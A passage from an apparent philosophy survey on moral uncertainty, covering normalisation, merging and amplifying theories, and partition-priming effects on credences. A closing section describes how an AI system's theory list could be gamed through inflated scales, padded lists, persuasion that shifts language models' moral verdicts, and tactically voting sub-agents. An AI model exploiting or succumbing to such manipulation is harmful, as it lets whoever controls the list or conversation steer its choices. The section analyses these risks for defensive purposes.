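| T1 (ordinal) | 4/9 | Best | Middle | Worst |
| T2 | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| T3 | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

T2 and T3 are comparable, so the agent merges them. Weighting them by her credences gives A 40/9, B 50/9 and C 60/9. The merged theory therefore ranks C first, and its total credence of 5/9 exceeds the 4/9 in T1, so she should choose C.

Now suppose she loses all her credence in T2, and the ratio between the other two stays the same. T1 then has 4/7 and T3 has 3/7, so A wins. Giving up T2 has moved her towards A, even though A was the best option on T2.

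This violates Updating Consistency. Under that condition, an option that is chosen and is best on some theory should still be chosen if the agent's credence in that theory rises and the ratios between her other credences stay the same. Here, A wins when the agent has no credence in T2, but raising her credence in T2 to 2/9 makes A lose.

The failure arises, like the difference in the four-option example, because the procedure restores the spread that averaging removes. T2 and T3 are exact opposites, so they mostly cancel out. If we put each on a scale from −1 to 1, their weighted average is (−0.2, 0, 0.2), which has only a fifth of the original spread. The procedure then gives that small remainder the full weight of 5/9. In the four-option example, restoring the spread helped two versions that agreed that a was better than d. Here it turns a narrow disagreement over A and C into strong support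 for C. An agent who normalises the average has to accept both results.

Tarsney pointed out to MacAskill and colleagues that the problem can arise even without ordinal theories or more than one step. In his example, T1 assigns 20, 10 and 0 to options A, B and C. T2 is incomparable with T1, and its values depend on a fact about the world. It assigns 20, 10 and 0 if the fact holds, and 0, 10 and 20 if it does not. The agent has credence 4/9 in T1, 2/9 in T2 with the fact and 3/9 in T2 without it. If she averages over the facts before normalising, T2 assigns 8, 10 and 12. Variance normalisation stretches these values, so C wins. If she then learns that the fact does not hold, A wins, although she has lost credence in a possibility on which A was best.

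MacAskill and colleagues tentatively reply that the agent should take a single expectation over moral and factual possibilities together. They note that this overrides moral theories that reject expected utility. For example, she would average over a gamble's outcomes even for a theory that ranks gambles by their worst outcome. They treat such attitudes to risk as part of a theory of rationality, and their account of uncertainty does not cover theories of rationality.

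### Pooling the variance of comparable theories

MacAskill and colleagues very tentatively endorse a one-step rule instead of the multi-step procedure. The agent keeps comparable theories separate but gives them a single scaling factor. She calculates the variance of all the numbers on their common scale and sets it equal to the variance of each incomparable theory. For an ordinal theory, she uses the variance of its Borda scores. She then multiplies every normalised score by the credence in its theory and adds up the results.

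Using a shared factor preserves the comparisons within a group, which normalising each theory separately would distort. The one-step rule also handles the case where the multi-step procedure fails. T2 and T3 keep their original spread, so they largely cancel each other out, and A ranks first both before and after the change of credence.

But pooling does not make merging harmless. In the four-option example, the versions' pooled variance is 1, so the rule leaves their scores as they are and again recommends d. If the agent aligns the versions' means and weights them by credence, statistics offers a general explanation:

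pooled variance = variance of the merged theory + average disagreement between versions

where the disagreement about an option is the variance of its scores across the versions. In the example, the merged theory has a variance of 0.5. The versions agree about a and d and have a disagreement of 1 about b and c, which averages 0.5. Merging removes the disagreement from the sum, so the agent divides by a smaller number and the view gains influence.

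The means need to be aligned because a theory's zero point is arbitrary. If she wrote version 2 as (101, 99, 101, 99), it would rank the options the same way, but the pooled variance would rise from 1 to 2,501. Each version would then have only about a fiftieth of its original influence.

A high-stakes theory can have a similar effect on the theories it is comparable with. Tarsney gives this example, in which T1 and T2 are comparable with each other but not with T3.

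| Theory | Credence | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 3/10 | 1 | 0 | −1,000,000,000 |
| T2 | 4/10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T3 | 3/10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent has 70% credence that X is better than Y. But the enormous figure for Z inflates the pooled variance of T1 and T2, so they have almost no influence over the choice between X and Y, and T3 makes Y win. If she lost her credence in T1, her credence would be 4/7 in T2 and 3/7 in T3, and X would win. Here too, she would move towards X by giving up a theory that favoured it.

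Tarsney concludes that the one-step rule violates Updating Consistency even when all the uncertainty is moral. He thinks a rule could avoid such violations only if all theories were comparable by their content, so that it never needed a statistical method. He finds this very implausible, and tentatively defends a two-stage procedure as the least bad option. Under this procedure, the agent groups theories for which the same rule is best, applies that rule within each group, and then combines the results with a rule that works for theories of any structure, such as My Favourite Option.

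Pooling also changes the effect of amplification. Suppose, in a calculation made here, that a view forms a comparability class of its own, and that the agent moves 1% of her credence in it to an amplified version with k = 10. The view's expected amplification becomes

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09

If its original variance was 1 and both versions have the same mean, the credence-weighted pooled variance is

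0.99 × 1² + 0.01 × 10² = 1.99

Its influence is therefore 1.09 / √1.99 = 0.77, or 77% of what it was, because the amplified version has raised the view's average stakes by 9% but its standard deviation by 41%. Amplifying part of a view thus reduces the view's influence, whereas on a fixed common scale it would increase that influence. As k grows, the view's influence falls towards the square root of the amplified version's share of the credence. In this case, that limit is 10% of the original influence.

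The result depends heavily on how the agent pools the two versions. If she gives them equal weight regardless of credence, the pooled variance is (1 + 100) / 2 = 50.5, and the view keeps only 1.09 / √50.5 = 15% of its influence. Equal weighting also makes the rule vulnerable to exact duplication. If she lists the ordinary version 99 times, each with 1% of the view's credence, the pooled variance falls to 1.99 and the view keeps 77% of its influence. Tarsney assumes weighting by credence in his own example because a class will generally contain infinitely many possible theories, whose collective variance would be undefined without such weights.

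### The rules compared

The table covers the four changes to the agent's list. Refinement means splitting a theory into comparable versions that agree on the numbers for the available options but differ elsewhere. Merging means averaging theories that may disagree about those options, on a common scale where one exists. The normalisation rows assume that the agent normalises over only the available options. If she uses a wider set, refinement can also change the verdict, because the versions are no longer perfectly correlated. Under every rule, merging or amplification can change the verdict, as the proof requires.

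| Rule | Exact duplication | Refinement | Merging | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory, counting theories that never prescribe differently as one | No effect | Can change the verdict | Can change the verdict | No effect |
| Following the favourite comparability class | No effect | No effect | No effect within a class | Can change the verdict within a class |
| My Favourite Option | No effect | No effect | Can change the verdict | No effect |
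| Expected choiceworthiness on a common scale | No effect | No effect | No effect | Can change the verdict |
| Range normalisation of each theory | No effect | No effect | Safe if versions share a best option, a worst option and a range | No effect |
| Variance normalisation of each theory | No effect | No effect | Safe if versions have the same structure | No effect |
| Multi-step procedure | No effect | No effect | No effect within a class | Can change the verdict if theories in a class differ in structure |
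| One-step rule, pooling by credence | No effect | No effect | Can change the verdict | Can change the verdict |
| Nash bargaining, weighted by credence | No effect | No effect | Can change the verdict | No effect |

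## How the list of theories shapes the credences

All the results so far about splitting a view assume that the agent's total credence in it stays the same. But people who are asked how probable each theory on a list is may give a view more total credence when it is split into more entries.

### One share per entry

Suppose the agent has no idea how probable her theories are, so she gives every theory on her list the same credence. She lists one rights view, which favours refraining (B) by 10, and one utilitarian view, which favours killing (A) by 30. Each gets 50%, so the case for A, 0.5 × 30 = 15, outweighs the case for B, 0.5 × 10 = 5. If she instead lists four versions of the rights view, each favouring B by 10, the five theories get 20% each. The case for B is then 0.8 × 10 = 8, the case for A is 0.2 × 30 = 6, and she should refrain.

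In general, with n entries for the rights view and m for the utilitarian view, B has the higher expected choiceworthiness exactly when 10 × n is greater than 30 × m, so what the agent should do depends only on whether the rights view has more than three times as many entries as the utilitarian view. Duplicate entries affect the result only by changing the credences she puts into the formula. The same is true of every other rule that weights theories by credence. Under My Favourite Theory, all the entries tie.

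Amplified theories make the problem worse. If the agent starts with one entry for each view and adds an amplified utilitarian view with k = 4, each of the three entries gets a third of her credence. The case for A is then (30 + 120) / 3 = 50 and the case for B is 3.3. The case for A was three times as strong as the case for B and is now 15 times as strong, because the extra entry doubles the odds of utilitarianism and raises the view's expected amplification from 1 to 2.5.

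*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* states the old idea behind equal shares, which is to assign probability 1/K to each of K mutually exclusive events when nothing is known about their likelihoods. This makes sense for a die, because its six faces are physically alike. Moral theories have no such symmetry, so an agent who wants to apply the principle must already know what counts as one theory.

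Few people would assign credences just by counting the theories on a list, but even a slight tendency to do so can change which option has the highest expected choiceworthiness. Suppose that, if the list had no influence on her, the agent would have 80% credence in the rights view and 20% in utilitarianism. Her actual credences lie a fraction w of the way from these figures to equal credence in each listed theory. A has the highest expected choiceworthiness once her credence in utilitarianism exceeds 25%.

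| Entries for the rights view | Entries for utilitarianism | Utilitarian credence under equal shares | w needed for A to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | More than 16.7% |
| 1 | 3 | 75% | More than 9.1% |
| 1 | 9 | 90% | More than 7.1% |
| 4 | 1 | 20% | A never wins |

If Tracy had divided her credence equally among utilitarianism and her 98 versions of prioritarianism, she would have had 99% credence in prioritarianism, almost the same as the 98% she has. If she had counted prioritarianism as one theory, an equal division would have given each view 50%. Her case therefore counts against My Favourite Theory only to the extent that she has good reasons for her 98% credence in prioritarianism.

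### Naming the parts of a hypothesis

Psychologists have studied how descriptions affect judgements of probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. They call a description a hypothesis. Each hypothesis H has some degree of support, s(H), which reflects the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability of H rather than an alternative A is

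P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

"Natural causes" and "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" describe the same deaths, but the longer description can have more support because it brings particular causes to mind. Tversky and Koehler call listing the particulars in this way unpacking. Their experiments confirmed that unpacking a hypothesis raises its judged probability and unpacking the alternative lowers it. The probabilities add up to 1 when people judge only two hypotheses, but when they judge more, the probability of a whole tends to be lower than the sum of the probabilities of its parts, a pattern known as subadditivity.

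In the running case, suppose the rights view has a support of 4 and utilitarianism has a support of 1, which gives the agent's usual credences of 80% and 20%. If she unpacks utilitarianism into several versions and its support rises to 1.5, her credence in it becomes 1.5 / 5.5 = 27.3%, and A wins by 8.2 to 7.3. A wins if the support for utilitarianism rises by more than a third while the support for the rights view stays at 4. If she also unpacks the rights view and its support rises to 6, her credence in utilitarianism returns to 20%.

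People can also be drawn towards equal shares when nobody has listed the possibilities for them. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, compared two questions about the same event. Asking how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week suggests two possibilities, that Sunday is the hottest day or that it is not, and so a starting point of 1/2. Asking how likely it is that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven possibilities and a starting point of 1/7. People's answers lean towards the starting point that the wording suggests.

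The same could happen with an agent who is considering seven moral theories. If she asks "Is utilitarianism true?", she might give it a credence of 1/2, but if she asks "Which of these theories is true?", she might give it only 1/7. Suppose utilitarianism favours A over B by 30 and each of the other six theories favours B over A by 10. Then A has the higher expected choiceworthiness if her credence in utilitarianism is 1/2, but B does if it is 1/7.

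Decision analysts face this problem too, because they often ask people to assign probabilities to a prepared list of events that covers every possibility. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that the answers are biased towards a uniform distribution over the listed events. They suggest that people typically start from equal probabilities and then adjust. In Fox and Levav's *Partition-Edit-Count* (2004), people solving conditional probability problems seemed to rule out some events, count the rest and report a ratio. Grouping the events differently changed their answers.

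The bias can also affect an agent who gives a range, such as "between 10% and 40%", instead of a single figure because she does not know which list is right. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people's ranges also depended on the list.

The evidence for these effects is good but not uniform. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 American participants recruited online. By their preregistered criterion, the replication mostly succeeded. They found partition dependence in scenarios from three of the four studies, though the effects were weaker than in the original, and they call the effect more nuanced and context-dependent than expected. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications,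 lists the outcome as mixed.

Unpacking an event into an unlikely part and a remainder can also lower its judged probability, as *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) notes. Listing utilitarianism as "the version on which insects matter as much as people, or some other version" might therefore make it seem less plausible. The claim that people's probabilities for two exhaustive alternatives add up to 1 also has exceptions. In experiments by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, the sum was sometimes more than 1 and sometimes less.

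Tests on AI models show a similar variety. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked two models for the probability of each of three labels separately, on items where exactly one label applied. One model, Jev, gave probabilities that summed to 1.14 on average and to more than 1 on 159 of 160 items, much as support theory would predict for people. The other, Qwen3.8-27B, gave probabilities that summed to 0.71 on average and to less than 1 on 132 items. So a longer list may not always add to a view's credence, and a correction that works for one system may not work for another.

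None of these experiments asked about moral theories, so we can only infer how they bear on ethics. Tversky and Koehler found more subadditivity when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. Moral theories have no frequencies to judge, which suggests that the effects could be strong in ethics. But someone who has thought about ethics for years may have firm opinions that a new list would hardly affect.

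A change of credence can be justified. If seeing a version of utilitarianism spelled out reminds the agent of a good argument for it, she has a reason to become more confident. To check whether the change is justified, she could spell out the rival view in as much detail and see whether the change persists. This is difficult when one view has many more versions than the other, as commonsense morality does compared with classical utilitarianism. She could instead divide her credence between broad families of theories before dividing it within each family, so that adding a version only affects credences within its family. But her credences would then depend on how she chose the families, as they previously depended on how she listed the theories, and she needs a reason for that choice.

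### Credence in values instead of theories

In *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020), Jennifer Rose Carr proposes doing without a list of theories. She defends maximising expected value, with the agent's credences in hypotheses about how much value her options have rather than in moral theories. Aboodi (2022) explains in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* that Carr means the values that the correct moral theory assigns, whichever theory that is. The agent can be unsure about these values without having any theory in mind.

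In the running case, she would have 80% credence that B is better by 10 and 20% credence that A is better by 30. If two forms of utilitarianism both favour A by 30, they amount to one hypothesis about this choice, so it isn't counted twice. Refining a theory also makes no difference unless it changes the values of her options. In effect, Carr's method has a built-in test for whether she has changed her beliefs or only redescribed them.

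By contrast, Makins takes values from the agent's own desires but uses her credences in theories, so the length of the list can still influence an agent who follows his rule.

Carr's proposal removes the need to individuate theories, but the agent still has to choose how to describe the possible values. Suppose she considers four possibilities: B is better, A is better by up to 20, A is better by 20 to 40, and A is better by more than 40. If she divided her credence equally among them, she would have 75% credence that A is better. If she had considered only whether A or B was better, an equal division would have given her 50%. The bias that Fox and Clemen found could therefore affect her too. It may be easier to correct, however, because the possible differences in value lie along a line. She can draw the boundaries elsewhere and check whether her credences still add up, without having to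 decide whether two theories are the same.

Amplification becomes a question about the size of the gaps. If she moves half of her utilitarian credence from a gap of 30 to a gap of 60, she has now clearly changed her mind, whereas doubling the gaps on every hypothesis at once only changes the unit.

### Where the shared unit comes from

The gaps must still be in the same unit. Aboodi agrees that an agent who has credences in hypotheses that share a unit no longer faces the problem of comparing theories. But it is difficult to justify such credences, and Aboodi argues that dropping theories does not remove this difficulty.

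In Aboodi's example, Extani* wonders whether it is permissible to eat fish. He has found a blog in which the philosopher Peter Singer recommends maximising the expected value of a function F₁, and a manuscript in which W. D. Ross, who held that we have several basic duties, recommends a function F₂. Extani* is thinking only about which function will give the right answer, not about Singer's and Ross's theories. Yet he has no reason to think that a unit of F₁ is worth a unit of F₂, so he faces the scale problem again.

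Aboodi traces the problem to starting with hypotheses that do not refer to a common unit. It is then hard to see how the agent could learn the facts that would fix an exchange rate, if such facts exist. People whose doubts come from trusting different experts or from disagreeing with their peers are typically in this position.

The proposal works better for another kind of uncertainty, in which someone's own intuitions conflict. Inti is also deciding whether to eat a fish. It seems to her that animal suffering is negligible compared with human concerns, but she suspects that this intuition is a prejudice in favour of her own species. She first assumes that the intuition is correct and assigns a value of 0 to a neutral action, 1 to eating the fish, and −1 to avoiding it, which would leave her craving unsatisfied. She then assumes that the intuition is mistaken and evaluates the same options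 in the same unit.

| Inti's options | Animal suffering is negligible (50%) | Animal suffering matters as much as human suffering (50%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the fish | 1 | −6 | −2.5 |
| Avoid it | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She should avoid the fish. Aboodi holds that her comparison is justified because she constructed both hypotheses herself with the same unit in mind, so she did not have to discover an exchange rate between views that other people had developed separately.

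The example depends heavily on the −1 that appears twice in the bottom row. Aboodi stipulates that Inti's evidence decisively supports treating an unsatisfied craving as equally bad on both hypotheses. She might instead have concluded that if humans are no more important than animals, human concerns matter only a fifth as much as she had thought. On the second hypothesis, eating would then be worth −1.2 and avoiding −0.2. The expected values would be −0.1 for eating and −0.6 for avoiding, so she should eat. Thomas also had to decide which value to hold fixed when he came to value humans and animals equally. A person's intuitions may settle which value to hold fixed, but having conflicting intuitions does not guarantee that they will. Aboodi claims only that some people in Inti's position could justify their figures.

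Aboodi also requires that no two of Inti's hypotheses have the same practical implications in every possible situation of uncertainty about the facts. Inti therefore cannot count a hypothesis twice, or add an amplified version of the second hypothesis that multiplies its values by 4, putting eating at −24 and avoiding at −4. Under the same condition, Sophie could not have separate credences in Benthamite and kinship utilitarianism. Someone who finds her two views distinct will think the condition too strict. Once a hypothesis about negligible animal suffering has fixed the unit, −24 and −6 represent different degrees of badness for eating the fish.

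The condition does not exclude near-duplicates. Suppose Inti has three versions of the first hypothesis that agree about fish and disagree about dogs. They differ in some possible situations, so she may list all three. If she divided her credence equally among these three and the second hypothesis, eating would be worth (1 + 1 + 1 − 6) / 4 = −0.75, and she should eat. She can avoid this by using only hypotheses about the options at hand, as Carr proposes, because the three versions are then the same hypothesis. The advantage over a list of theories disappears if she extends each hypothesis to every choice she might face.

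Aboodi's last variation is Inti*, who differs from Inti only in thinking of her two hypotheses as moral theories, or as families of theories. Her comparisons are as well justified as Inti's, so the justification depends on how the agent arrived at her hypotheses, not on whether she calls them theories. Aboodi suspects that Carr's proposal may work only where an agent could also have justified comparing theories directly, and notes that Carr gives no case where the proposal works but direct comparison could not be justified. If the suspicion is correct, the proposal's main advantage is that it makes individuation less important, not that it supplies a common scale.

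### Too many theories

So far the agent has had a list of theories that she could finish writing. Nicolas Côté's *There is no such thing as expected moral choice worthiness* challenges the assumption that there is always such a list. Côté argues that expected choiceworthiness is undefined on reasonable and extremely minimal definitions of a moral theory. He also concludes that any account of how to decide under moral uncertainty must have pathological results. The journal's later correction concerns only the abstract, which had been the wrong one, and does not change the results.

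A simple argument, different from Côté's proof, shows how a permissive definition can cause this kind of trouble. Lloyd defines a moral theory as a maximally consistent conjunction of propositions about moral facts, so a theory must answer every moral question. Suppose there are infinitely many independent yes-or-no questions in ethics. If every consistent pattern of answers is a theory, there are as many theories as there are infinite sequences of yes and no. The theories are then uncountable, meaning that even an infinite list could not include them all.

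The agent cannot give all of these theories positive credence. At most one theory can have a credence above 1/2, at most two above 1/3, and in general at most n − 1 above 1/n. She could therefore list every theory with positive credence, but most theories would not be on the list. Adding up p × CW over the list leaves out the rest, which may together have all of her credence, just as a dart may be certain to land somewhere on a dartboard although each point has zero probability.

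The expectation can still be defined when there are uncountably many theories. Mathematicians handle the points on a dartboard by assigning probabilities to regions instead of individual points and replacing the sum with an integral. An agent who thinks a theory's amplification factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2 faces uncountably many versions of the theory, and their average factor is 1.5. The method can fail if the average is infinite, as it is for some ways of spreading credence over amplified theories, or if there are too many theories even for an integral.

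As an example of the second kind, suppose that for every infinite number there is a theory on which extra people stop adding value once the population reaches that number. These theories are strange but consistent. There is no set of all infinite numbers, because for any set of them there is a number larger than all its members. So there is no set of all these theories either. Standard probability theory assigns probabilities only to subsets of some set, so the agent cannot have an ordinary distribution over all the theories, let alone average over them.

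The easiest assumption to give up is that every consistent set of moral claims counts as a theory. If a theory must be something a person could state in finitely many words, the theories can all go on one infinite list, and the agent can give them credences that add up to 1. She still cannot give them equal credences, because the total would be infinite if each credence were positive and zero if each were zero. She must therefore favour some theories, perhaps simpler ones, and even then an option's expected choiceworthiness may be infinite.

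She could also give up the assumption that her credences must cover every theory. If her list contains only a rights view and a utilitarian view, the sum is always defined, but she is then certain that one of them is true. Carr's approach also reduces the number of hypotheses. If the gap between A and B is always an ordinary number in a shared unit, she needs only a distribution over numbers, however many theories imply each gap. But this helps only if she can form opinions about the gaps without having credences in the theories. Côté's broader conclusion is also meant to apply to every account of moral uncertainty.

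A more modest option is to keep a short list and add an entry for theories the agent has not thought of. She must then estimate how strongly these unknown theories favour A or B, with little basis for doing so. Support theory also suggests that she will give the extra entry too little credence, because unpacking the named views raises their judged probability and lowers that of the unnamed ones.

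## Whether an AI system's theory set can be gamed

Some voting systems give voters little to gain by lying about their preferences. Defenders of Condorcet extensions, which elect any option that would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote, often cite this advantage. MacAskill and colleagues give it no weight when theories take the place of voters, because the decision-maker knows which theories she has credence in and how each one evaluates her options, so a theory's preferences cannot be misreported.

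The reply is convincing for someone thinking in private. If she believes that the utilitarian view favours killing by 30 but writes down 60, she misleads only herself. But the reply assumes that she supplies her own numbers and knows what she believes, and either assumption can fail for an AI system. Developers may write its list of theories, survey respondents may supply its credences, and training may give it moral dispositions that nobody wrote down. Someone who wants a particular verdict could bias the list or argue with the system in conversation, and a system that can revise its own theories could introduce a bias on its own.

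### Agents built with several theories

Kyle Bogosian proposed in 2017 that engineers design machines to be uncertain about morality. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) reports two of his reasons: moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate, and a machine that follows only one of so many competing theories will probably decide wrongly. Bogosian recommended maximising expected choiceworthiness but provided no concrete algorithms or experiments.

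In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain reward, to train agents on small grids that represent trolley problems. A trolley moves towards a group of 1 to 10 people, and the agent can divert it onto one bystander by reaching a switch in time. In other versions, the agent can push a large man onto the track, lie to a guard who protects him, or trigger a "doomsday" that harms a great many people. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes.

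Ecoffet and Lehman first tried expected choiceworthiness. When diverting the trolley saves five people and kills one, it is better by 4 on the utilitarian theory and worse by 1 on the deontological one, so the agent diverts it if its credence in utilitarianism exceeds 20%. Multiplying the deontological numbers by 10 raises this threshold to 71%. For any credence between 20% and 71%, whoever chooses the scale therefore determines whether the agent diverts the trolley. Ecoffet and Lehman hold that there is no fact about which version of deontology is correct. They suggest that researchers who think a common scale exists could ask human experts for it, or infer it from what the experts would do under moral uncertainty.

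In their second method, Nash voting, a separate neural network represents each theory. Each network has a budget of votes and learns to spend it to get the best results by its own theory. The networks are themselves agents, and they vote tactically. In one task the agent can push the large man, divert the trolley onto two people, or do nothing. Diverting is the natural compromise when X is large, but the agent almost never chose it, because the network whose theory had slightly more credence could impose its first choice. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the networks against opponents whose theory varied at random, the agent sometimes compromised. They also suggest, but did not test, that a network might learn to create high-stakes situations for its rival so that the rival runs out of votes.

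The third method, variance voting, calculates each theory's votes from its values, so votes cannot be cast tactically. The agent compromised when its credences were fairly even, and multiplying the deontological numbers by 10 made no difference. Calculated votes can still be inaccurate. A standard learning algorithm calculated the utilitarian values as if utilitarianism would also control the next step, so the agent often lied to the guard and then failed to push the man, which is pointless on both theories. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by training on the actions the agent actually took next.

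The reply about lying therefore holds for only some designs. It also does not cover the people who supply the values and credences.

### Writing the list

Ecoffet and Lehman assume that credences come from the designer's beliefs or a survey of stakeholders. A survey gives respondents the usual incentive to lie, since someone with 60% credence in a view can report 100% to pull the average towards it. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) instead uses a statistical model that sorts people into a small number of classes with distinct moral preferences. Training data can also determine which theories a system uses, in place of an explicit list. *MoralReason* (2025) trains language-model agents to apply utilitarian, deontological or virtue-ethical reasoning, using 680 ambiguous scenarios with examples of each kind.

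The author of an AI system's theory set can influence its choices without changing the credences, by changing the scale on which a theory scores the options. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that can save one person it has seen in the room on the right, or break into a room on the left where there is a 50% chance of finding four people. Its utilitarian theory scores left at −1 and right at −2. Its deontological theory scores them at −10,000 and −1,000, because it treats saving a person in immediate danger as close to an absolute duty. With only 1% credence in deontology, expected choiceworthiness is −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right. With these scores, the robot goes right as long as its credence in deontology exceeds about 0.011%.

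Szabo and colleagues would replace the average with a trimmed mean, which discards extreme values, or with the median. They prove that the median never lets a low-credence theory dominate. The median would also limit how much an author could gain by inflating a scale, but it would ignore how much is at stake.

If a system chooses a theory at random, in proportion to credence, even a theory with very low credence can determine what it does. Suppose someone adds a theory with 0.1% credence that favours a catastrophe. If the system draws a theory at every step, it has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of drawing this one at least once in 1,000 steps. Ecoffet and Lehman reject random choice for this reason.

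Normalising protects the system against inflated scales, but an author can still misstate a theory's structure. Stuart Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* considers utility functions that score each policy an agent could follow. It reports that no normalisation can always remove the incentive to lie, unless one function alone determines the result or the agent sometimes chooses a policy that scores worse than another on every function. Adding a compromise, M, to the running case shows how a lie could work.

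| Option | Rights view (80%) | Utilitarian view (20%) | Total after range normalisation | Total if the author scores M at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: kill one to save several | 0 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| M: compromise | 8 | 15 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| B: refrain | 10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

An author who sympathises with utilitarianism can get M chosen instead of B by falsely claiming that M is as good as A on the utilitarian view. The range of the utilitarian numbers is still 30, so normalising does not correct the lie. Armstrong reports that variance normalisation somewhat resists lying if the liar does not know the other functions in advance. He also suspects that range normalisation encourages extortion, because the worst possible outcome affects the scale.

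Credences that vary from option to option would give an author still more control. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) build on this line of work by arguing that a system should trust a theory less where its verdict is unreliable. Their robot must choose between a burning room that contains scarce insulin and one that contains an unconscious patient. It has no time to work out how many lives the insulin would save, so it lowers its credence in utilitarianism when evaluating the insulin room but not the patient's room. This is sensible, but such adjustments can make the robot choose an option that every theory ranks below the alternative. In their example, the two theories are act utilitarianism and two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules in familiar situations and calculates consequences in new ones.

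| Theory | Insulin room: value | Insulin room: credence | Patient's room: value | Patient's room: credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 60% | 0 | 13% |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 40% | 3 | 87% |

Both theories rate the insulin room higher by 1, yet the patient's room scores higher overall, by 2.61 to 2.2. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and do not think it is necessarily a fault. But the result depends on an arbitrary zero point. Subtracting 3 from both of the two-level theory's values makes the insulin room score higher, by 1 to 0. Szabo and Modgil also prove that contextual adjustments can produce any set of credences, so in cases like this one, whoever controls the adjustments can give the higher score to an option that every theory rates lower.

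An author could also pad the list with near-copies of a favoured theory. This increases the theory's total weight if the system gives every entry equal credence, but has no effect if the copies divide a fixed credence between them. The nearest formal work in AI alignment concerns duplicated answers in preference data rather than duplicated theories. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and an algorithm infers a reward for each answer. They prove that adding a near-copy of an answer can significantly change the rewards the standard algorithm infers. The algorithm ranks answers by how often they beat the others on average, so the ranking depends on how many copies of each rival the data contain.

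Their remedy is to weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. For example, if the answers are three corners of a square, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside the last corner gives the two neighbours a combined weight of 0.42 and only slightly lowers the other two weights. Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to write them and to simulate three types of annotator. Extra copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard algorithm, but hardly changed the average rewards under the weighted one.

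These results do not carry over directly, because in voting terms answers are candidates and theories are voters. A developer could still borrow the idea and assign credence to regions of a space of theories instead of to entries. She would then need a measure of how far apart two theories are. Her choice of measure would matter a great deal for amplified theories, because an amplified theory is at zero distance from the original if she compares how the two rank options, but may be very far from it if she compares the numbers they assign.

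### Arguing with the system

A user who cannot edit the list may still be able to persuade the system to add a high-stakes theory, even without convincing it that the theory is true. In the running case, 0.1% credence in a version of utilitarianism amplified 68 times is enough to reverse the verdict, and an open-minded system might give that much credence to almost any coherent view. Armstrong's post mentions an "exponential" utilitarianism, which multiplies average utility by 2 to the power of the population. For 10,000 people the multiplier has more than 3,000 digits, so if the system accepts the scale, no credence it could plausibly state would be low enough to stop the theory from determining the verdict.

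Several experiments have tested how easily language models change their moral judgements. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models questions with two possible answers, then asked again after adding that experts or most people favoured one of them. On factual questions, models corrected a wrong answer 40% of the time when the added claim favoured the right one, and abandoned a right answer 32% of the time when it favoured the wrong one. On moral questions, both rates were 37%. Asking the models to reason first raised both rates, and telling them to ignore other people's opinions lowered both.

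Before any pressure, the models in Kim and Flanigan's study matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A model that cannot identify the benchmark's answers can hardly be more receptive to claims that favour them, so this result weakens Kim and Flanigan's conclusion that the models cannot tell good moral pressure from bad. How often the models changed their answers after an endorsement that contained no argument is more important for assessing the risk of manipulation. The rates varied widely. Under misleading pressure, GPT-4o abandoned 13% of its benchmark-approved moral answers and GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68%.

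Actual arguments can have larger effects. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had models discuss moral dilemmas and potentially unsafe requests with one another. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after a debate, and in 72.7% after another model tried to persuade it with information. The figures for Claude 4 Sonnet were 24.9% and 27.2%. All four rates combine the moral dilemmas with the potentially unsafe requests, so the rates for ethics alone could be higher or lower. Some of the changes may also have been improvements.

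A user may be able to change a model's verdict without arguing, by telling the story from a different point of view. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on everyday disputes from an online forum and found that their verdicts were fairly robust to surface edits but highly sensitive to the narrator's point of view.

All these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade. In Kim and Flanigan's experiment, however, the models that did better on factual questions were no better at resisting misleading moral pressure. None of these studies gave a model a list of moral theories and then split, merged or amplified an entry, and no published experiment is known to have done so. Any estimate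 of how far the effects of argument and framing extend to theory lists is therefore a guess.

### When the system revises its own theories

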